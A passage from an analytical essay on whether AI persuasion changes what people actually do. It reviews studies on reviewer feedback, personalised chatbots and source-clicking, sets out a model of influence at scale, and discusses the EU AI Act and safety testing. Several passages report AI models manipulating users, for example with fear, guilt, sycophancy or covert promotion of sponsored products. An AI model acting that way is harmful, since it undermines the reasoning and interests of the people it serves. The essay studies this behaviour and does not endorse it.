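The ICLR trial recorded edits but not what reviewers thought of the tool. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the tool's feedback and interviewed nine of them. They report that 40 of the 51 (78.4%) intended to revise their review and 29 (56.9%) did, which they call a substantial gap between intention and action.

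If everyone who revised had first considered revising, at least 11 of the 40 considered it but did not do it. The formula from the first section then gives an intention–behaviour gap of 11 ÷ 40, or 27.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 43%.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample. Participants rated the statement "I considered revising my review after receiving feedback", which is weaker than saying they planned to revise it. The average rating was 4.59 out of 7, not far above the neutral 4. A reviewer who thought about the suggestions and decided they were wrong would count as having intended to revise but failed to do so. Of the 11 people who explained why they had not revised their review, many called the feedback unhelpful or unnecessary. Only a few, including one who wrote "It might be because of laziness",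 mentioned a lack of time or motivation.

Chen and colleagues also asked about considering and revising in the same survey, about two to seven months after the feedback arrived, so people who had made no changes may have remembered giving the matter more thought than they did. A better test would ask reviewers about their plans as soon as they had read the feedback, then check the saved versions of their reviews.

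Revision was also a yes-or-no answer that nobody checked, but the field trial of the same tool gives a rough comparison:

| | Share who revised | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by Chen and colleagues | 56.9% | Reviewers said so |
| Trial by Thakkar and colleagues | 26.6% | Saved versions of the reviews |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. As Chen and colleagues point out, reviewers who answered a survey about the tool probably also took more interest in its suggestions. Some may have counted changes of a word or two, which the trial ignored, and others may have claimed changes they never made. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't justify halving the 75.6% from the study of personal advice. Nearly everyone in that study answered the follow-up, so keen people are less likely to have distorted the result.

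People in the survey also acted on advice they did not think much of. On average, reviewers rated the feedback 4.24 out of 7 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive, and neither score was reliably different from neutral. Yet more than half said they had revised. One interviewee said of the tool, "I don't think it's very useful", but had added two or three sentences because of it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, people thought highly of the AI's advice but gave no more than the control group. People may act on advice they feel lukewarm about when the act is small and the advice says exactly what to do.

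More experienced reviewers were less likely to say they had revised their reviews, although they were about as likely to have considered it. They may have written better reviews to start with, or been more confident in them. One younger reviewer imagined a senior colleague asking why an expert would need an AI's opinion.

### Advice that continues for days

People who use a chatbot regularly may become more willing to act on what it tells them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the model started afresh each day, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

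People's stated willingness to take the advice rose over the five days in all three groups, as did their ratings of the model's competence and usefulness. There was no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. The topic also changed each day, and the first on the researchers' list, a "blueprint" for an ideal relationship, gives people less to act on than a discussion of boundaries with a particular person.

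The results for personalisation differed from those of Luettgau and colleagues. After the first conversation, people with either personalised version were less willing to take the AI's advice than the control group (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with a profile). By the fifth day, the estimated gap had halved for the profile version and shrunk by about a quarter for the memory version. The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so the early reluctance of its users must have come from its instructions to personalise or from chance.

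The two studies may not conflict. In one, people reported how receptive they were on the day, and in the other, they reported weeks later what they had done. Someone might find a chatbot presumptuous for seeming to know them, yet still get more use out of advice that fits their circumstances. But the benefit of personalisation in the earlier study was small, and the true effect could be close to zero.

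In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in all three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but in the chat logs, the number of personal details they disclosed rose faster over the five days with the memory version. Participants using that version disclosed an average of 3.34 details per conversation, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction.

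After the last conversation, participants did a task in which they listed unusual uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from an AI. People who had used the memory version accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, but no more impossible ones. They did not feel closer to the model or think it more competent. Here too, behaviour may have changed without a change in attitudes. But the result comes from one of many exploratory comparisons, and accepting a suggested use for a brick is very different from confronting a difficult relative.

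Conversation can weaken plans as well as strengthen them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial in which Soh and colleagues had people reflect on their careers on four days, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. By the end, the people who had talked with the AI were less committed to their career plans than those who had written alone. That could be good for someone with a bad plan, but a thoughtful conversation can also leave a person less ready to act by raising doubts or alternatives they had not considered.

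*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week experiment that suggests a way to separate the effect of advice from what people already planned to do. Some of its 1,400 participants held 12 conversations with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI. The prompts concerned unwise things that people were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Because the three versions respond differently to the same kinds of plans, comparing what people did after talking to each one would show whether the AI's response had changed their actions. The researchers asked about actions taken on the advice only as a secondary measure, since they were mainly interested in how people felt about dealing with other humans.

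### Usage data, chat logs and clicks

Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data as evidence that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. Researchers can also ask survey respondents whether they acted on the advice, but the respondents chose for themselves whether to consult an AI. Those who got a good result may also be the most likely to remember following what it said.

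Chat logs don't depend on memory, since they contain the exact words of the advice and the reply. They are good evidence of what people asked and what the AI recommended, but they usually don't show what happened after the conversation. An analyst could see Tom type "I might try it" but not what happened with the sausages. Some users come back and report how things went, but those who ignored the advice have less reason to do so.

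Logs record behaviour when people act on the same system, as the conference reviewers did. They also record whether people open a source, which matters because AI answers can contain errors, and people who think answers should be checked do not always check them.

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) studied 57 people using a scripted chatbot. Participants read three answers about coffee and heart health, one of which contained an error, and then answered three true-or-false questions for a small bonus. Each answer came with two links to accurate information. The chatbot encouraged participants to read them, but 38 of the 57 (67%) opened none.

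On average, participants trusted the chatbot and were satisfied with it. They rated its competence at about 11.4 on a scale from 3 to 15, where 9 is neutral. One reason participants didn't click the links was that simply having them was reassuring. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had provided sources, and added, "however, I did not double check it".

The chatbot had either a friendly style, with emojis and jokes, or a scientific one, with statistics and technical terms. Degachi and colleagues found that people visited the source pages more often with the friendly version, although trust and satisfaction did not differ reliably between the two. This looks like another change in behaviour without a change in attitude, but the evidence is fragile. The typical participant visited no source pages, while four people made more than 20 visits each, and a few such people in one group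 could have produced the result. The researchers' statistical model assumes that the variance of such counts is about equal to their average after accounting for the model's predictors. Across the whole sample, the variance was about 16 times the average, so the model may well have made a chance difference look reliable.

The styles also made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the chatbot or answered correctly. Some participants said they never open links in a chatbot because they use one to get their information in one place. Others said they usually check but had not needed to this time, which is hard to verify from a single session of about 18 minutes.

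## What the gap means for AI's influence on people's choices

If people often agree with a chatbot and then ignore its advice, as Tom does when he cooks sausages instead of lentils, chatbots may have less power over people than their persuasiveness suggests. The petition experiments suggest they may have more, because the AI won many signatures while hardly changing opinions. These two possibilities raise different concerns and suggest different things for regulators and developers to measure.

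### Does the gap protect people?

On the optimistic reading, people who talk with a persuasive AI mostly enjoy the conversation, accept the argument and carry on as before. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues fits this reading, since participants admired the AI's advice but gave no more than people who got no advice. AI's effects on opinions and donations also fade over several months, which fits the same reading.

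If the gap does protect people, the reason is more likely to be habit, effort and forgetting than an ability to spot bad arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Habit, effort and forgetting block good advice as well as bad, so they would stop Tom from cooking lentils as readily as from trying a quack cure.

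A general distrust of AI may not help much either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot representing a charity and could then donate. The researchers split participants at the median by how favourably they viewed AI, and the two groups' donations did not differ reliably. A small difference is still possible, because the result was close to significance (*p* = .07) and a median split discards information. One measure of attitude to charitable giving did predict donations, which rose by €0.73 for each extra point. By the principle of compatibility, attitude to giving should matter more than attitude to AI, because it is closer to the act of donating.

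Habit and effort protect people from an AI's influence best when following its advice takes weeks of work. They do little when a single click is enough, as when a chatbot steers someone towards a sponsored book. Some of the worst things a persuader could ask for, such as transferring savings to a fraudster, also take only one decision.

### Does the gap hide influence?

The pessimistic reading is that researchers who measure attitudes overlook people who act without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues call people who already agree but have not yet acted "arguably of greatest concern for real-world political influence". Their petition results are the best evidence for this view. In the second experiment, the conversation also raised by 6.1 percentage points the share of people who directed their charity earnings to the petition's organisation.

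This evidence has limits too. Many people may have signed just because the AI asked them to, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects would extend from acts that take little effort to decisions such as vaccination or dieting. Some of the influence may also have been hidden only because nobody asked people what they thought of signing.

Studies of attitudes can also exaggerate an AI's influence. In the health task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, a researcher who measured only beliefs would have overestimated how much the manipulative AI changed what people did.

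The gap between agreeing and acting limits an AI's influence when its advice takes sustained effort to follow, but much less when the advice calls for a quick act that suits what people already believe. Neither case can be used as a general rule for predicting how much a change in opinion will change behaviour.

### Influence at scale

An effect measured in one conversation doesn't show how much influence a system has over a population. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

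influence = people reached × share who hold the conversation × change in the chance of acting × share of the effect that lasts

The result is the number of extra people who act, or who are still acting at a later date. The last term is 1 for a signature and may be close to 0 for a diet.

Suppose a campaign builds a highly persuasive chatbot and sends out links to it, while the operator of a popular assistant has the assistant promote the same petition rather feebly. All the numbers here are invented:

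| | Campaign chatbot | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who hold the conversation | 2% | 2% |
| Change in the chance of signing | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 100% | 100% |
| **Extra signatures** | **400** | **4,000** |

The assistant is a tenth as persuasive as the campaign's chatbot but wins ten times as many signatures. Even if the campaign could double its chatbot's effect to 40 points, it would gain only 400 more signatures.

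The model multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the terms that vary most in practice matter most. Ben Tappin, one of the researchers on the petition experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The petition results fit his argument, since the best of the eight strategies raised signing only about 1.5 times as much as the worst. In the donation experiment, the AI's effect was about three times that of the professional canvassers, which is a large difference in skill but still much smaller than the differences in reach between popular and typical content.

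Tappin's argument needs care when applied to chatbots, because a company whose assistant already has hundreds of millions of users can't multiply its reach by 100, but it can change what the assistant recommends. The effect per conversation may therefore vary more than reach does. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

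The terms can also affect one another. People who would talk to a campaign's chatbot without being paid are probably more interested in the subject than the paid participants in the petition experiments. A campaign that reaches more people will also reach more who don't care about the subject, so both the share who talk to the chatbot and its effect on them may fall.

### When people start the conversation

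Getting people to talk is much easier when they want advice. Matthew Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look something up and 33% had used it as a companion.

If 68% of 1,000 such people ask an AI about one decision, and the advice changes the choice of 5% of those who ask, it changes 34 choices. If the campaign chatbot reached the same 1,000 people, 2% of them would talk to it, and its 20-point effect would produce 4 extra signatures.

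The 68% is a rough guide to AI's reach, because it doesn't measure how often people ask, what they ask about or whether they follow the AI's advice. Nearly half the young people in the US, the UK and Canada had used AI a few times at most in the past month. The 5% is invented, because Luettgau and colleagues' study of personal advice can't provide a real figure.

The 34 changed choices would also favor many different options, so their effects could largely cancel out in the total. If a company gave its assistant a slight preference for one employer, bank or party, some of those changes would instead favor the same option, and individual users would probably not notice.

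### Small effects that add up

AI may influence people who ask it for advice every week more than any one-off experiment can show. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) makes a similar point about television and social media. An experiment usually changes a tiny share of a person's lifetime exposure, so the total effect can be large even when the measured effect is small.

How much repeated effects build up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each conversation raises a person's chance of acting by 1 point and 40% of any effect survives a month, which is roughly what happened with political opinions after conversations with GPT-4o. If the effects simply add, monthly conversations would settle at a total of

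1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points

With weekly conversations, about 80% of the effect would survive from one to the next, and the total would settle at about 4.9 points.

Real effects may fade more slowly after the first month. If 40% of an effect remained after each month, only 1% would be left after five months, but in the newer experiments about 15% of AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. If behaviour followed the same pattern, the totals would be higher. But people may tire of hearing the same case, which would make the tenth conversation less effective than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

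### Changing opinions or winning signatures

A small effect on an easy action can help a campaign more than a large change in opinion. Suppose two chatbots each hold 100,000 conversations about a petition. One turns 15,000 people into supporters, and 3% of them sign, which adds 450 signatures. The other changes nobody's opinion but raises the signing rate by 2 percentage points, which adds 2,000 signatures.

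The ranking reverses if the campaign needs votes in a referendum ten months later. If a seventh of the new supporters kept their new view and voted accordingly, the first chatbot would have gained about 2,100 votes. The second would have gained none, unless signing had made people more likely to vote. Opinion ratings therefore measure influence on some outcomes better than on others, and a study is most useful when it measures the outcome people are worried about.

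### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats manipulation as a matter of behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative AI systems, but only if several conditions hold together. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists them in much this way:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
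- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- They cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, the full wording adds that the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a deceptive technique, but it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

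A change of opinion is therefore not enough for Article 5(1)(a) to apply. A chatbot that convinced a million people that a safe medicine was dangerous would probably fall outside it if they all kept taking the medicine and made no other decision because of what they had heard. The chatbot that secretly promoted books might meet the conditions on deception and changed decisions, but reading a different well-liked novel seems unlikely to cause significant harm. Petitions are harder to judge, because the person who signs may lose nothing even if the AI concealed its purpose.

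The Act's condition that people would not otherwise have taken the decision is a question of cause and effect. An experiment with a control group can answer it, but only on average. It can show that a chatbot redirected about 39 readers in 100, but not which 39, so distortion would be easier to prove for a group than for one person. The Act covers harm to groups, but courts and regulators would still have to decide whether many small losses add up to a significant one.

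The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the ban on manipulation in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The ban has been enforceable since August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action over prohibited practices. Without cases, it remains unclear how much evidence of changed behaviour a regulator would need.

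### What developers and safety institutes measure

The Act also provides for a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Akbulut and colleagues read the code, like Article 5, as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, also depends on scale, because it covers models whose reach significantly affects the EU market.

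A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait to see its effects in the world. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when an AI tries to get round a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person believes or does something against their own interests. DeepMind used this approach in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models.

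The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, defined persuasion more narrowly in a large study described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Participants rated their agreement with an issue before and after a conversation, and the institute compared their final opinions with those of a control group. These standards and tests therefore look at quite different things:

| | Techniques | Opinions | Behaviour | Harm |
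|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Not enough alone | Must be distorted | Must be significant |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Must exploit a vulnerability | Not enough alone | Must be distorted | Must be significant |
| Google DeepMind's test | Counts eight manipulative tactics | Measured | Measured | Not caused, for ethical reasons |
| UK AI Security Institute's study | Compared several strategies | Measured | Not part of its definition | Not part of its definition |

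Whether a test measures opinions or actions can affect which models look dangerous. The institute found that extra training on examples of persuasive conversations could make a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger ones. That is worrying if the training also makes models better at getting people to act, which a test of opinions can't show. Staff at the institute later helped run the petition experiments, which measured both opinions and actions.

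### Why counting manipulative messages does not predict success

Developers can count a model's manipulative messages before releasing it, but a higher count may not mean that the model will influence people more. When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to manipulate people about public policy, it used manipulative tactics in over three times as many replies but did not reliably change more beliefs or win more commitments.

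One likely reason is that some tactics backfire. In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it promoted. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. If four appeals to guilt each lowered the chance of signing by 1 percentage point and four attacks on opponents each raised it by 1 percentage point, the eight tactics together would have no net effect.

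The evidence on individual tactics is only suggestive. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, so the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. The analysis also covers many correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Ordinary arguments may also account for most of the change in beliefs, since the model changed many beliefs even when it wasn't instructed to manipulate. A few threats or appeals to guilt may add little, or may take the place of better arguments.

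Across 13 conditions in the experiments with expert persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions changed. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But the petition experiments suggest that the number of facts would not predict well whether people sign, so a measure that predicts changes in opinion may not predict behaviour.

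Manipulative messages are still worth counting. Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a wrong in itself, and most people would object to a chatbot that tried to frighten them even if it failed. But a low count does not prove that a model has little influence. A chatbot can redirect a reader's choice by describing every book blandly except the sponsored one, and none of the eight tactics on DeepMind's list clearly covers that.

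### Should an AI help people act on its advice?

If people often don't act on recommendations they agree with, developers could design chatbots to close the gap. The chatbot could ask Tom which evening he will cook, help him form an if–then plan and remind him at six o'clock. In the petition experiments, helping people plan was one of the AI's most effective strategies. Participants in the donation experiment also rated the AI above professional canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, and the lead was largest for helping them make a concrete plan.

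The best argument for helping people plan is that they often fail to do things they sincerely want to do. Tom would like to avoid a heart attack, but a chatbot that gives him sound advice about his diet and no help following it is of limited use. Withholding that help doesn't leave him free of influence either, since his habits and the supermarket's offers still affect what he eats. For people who already intend to act, help with planning serves a goal they chose themselves.

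The same help also works for goals that someone else chose, as it did in the petition experiments. A lentil importer could ask Tom the same questions about his evenings that his doctor would. A filter for lies and threats would not catch these questions because they contain neither.

Planning is also hard to classify under the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and leaving people room to deliberate, but an if–then plan works partly by reducing later deliberation. This helps Tom if he made the plan for his own reasons, but if a company led him into it for profit, the plan removes one of his chances to change his mind.

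The gap between agreeing and acting is sometimes useful, because people may have good reasons not to act that they haven't told the chatbot. "I might try it" can be a polite refusal. Someone who agrees to cook lentils on Thursdays may know that his children won't eat them, or that his wife cooks that day, and not have bothered to type it. A chatbot that treats every agreement as an intention the person needs help carrying out will push people to act despite objections they haven't mentioned. It could also help someone carry out a bad plan faster, especially if it has just flattered them about it.

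Developers could reduce these risks by having the chatbot ask permission before it moves from advice to planning, and by basing the plan on a goal that the user stated before the conversation. They could also disclose who benefits from a recommendation and add a delay before costly or irreversible acts. However, an extra question or a day's wait will also deter some people who would have been glad to act. A delay makes more sense for a pension transfer than for a small grocery purchase.

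To test whether a chatbot's help with planning serves users, researchers could record people's goals, then randomly assign some of them to use the chatbot. If it increased action on a sponsor's goals as much as on the users' own, the safeguards would have failed. The researchers would also need to ask people some weeks later whether they were glad they had acted, because a regretted purchase would otherwise count as a success.
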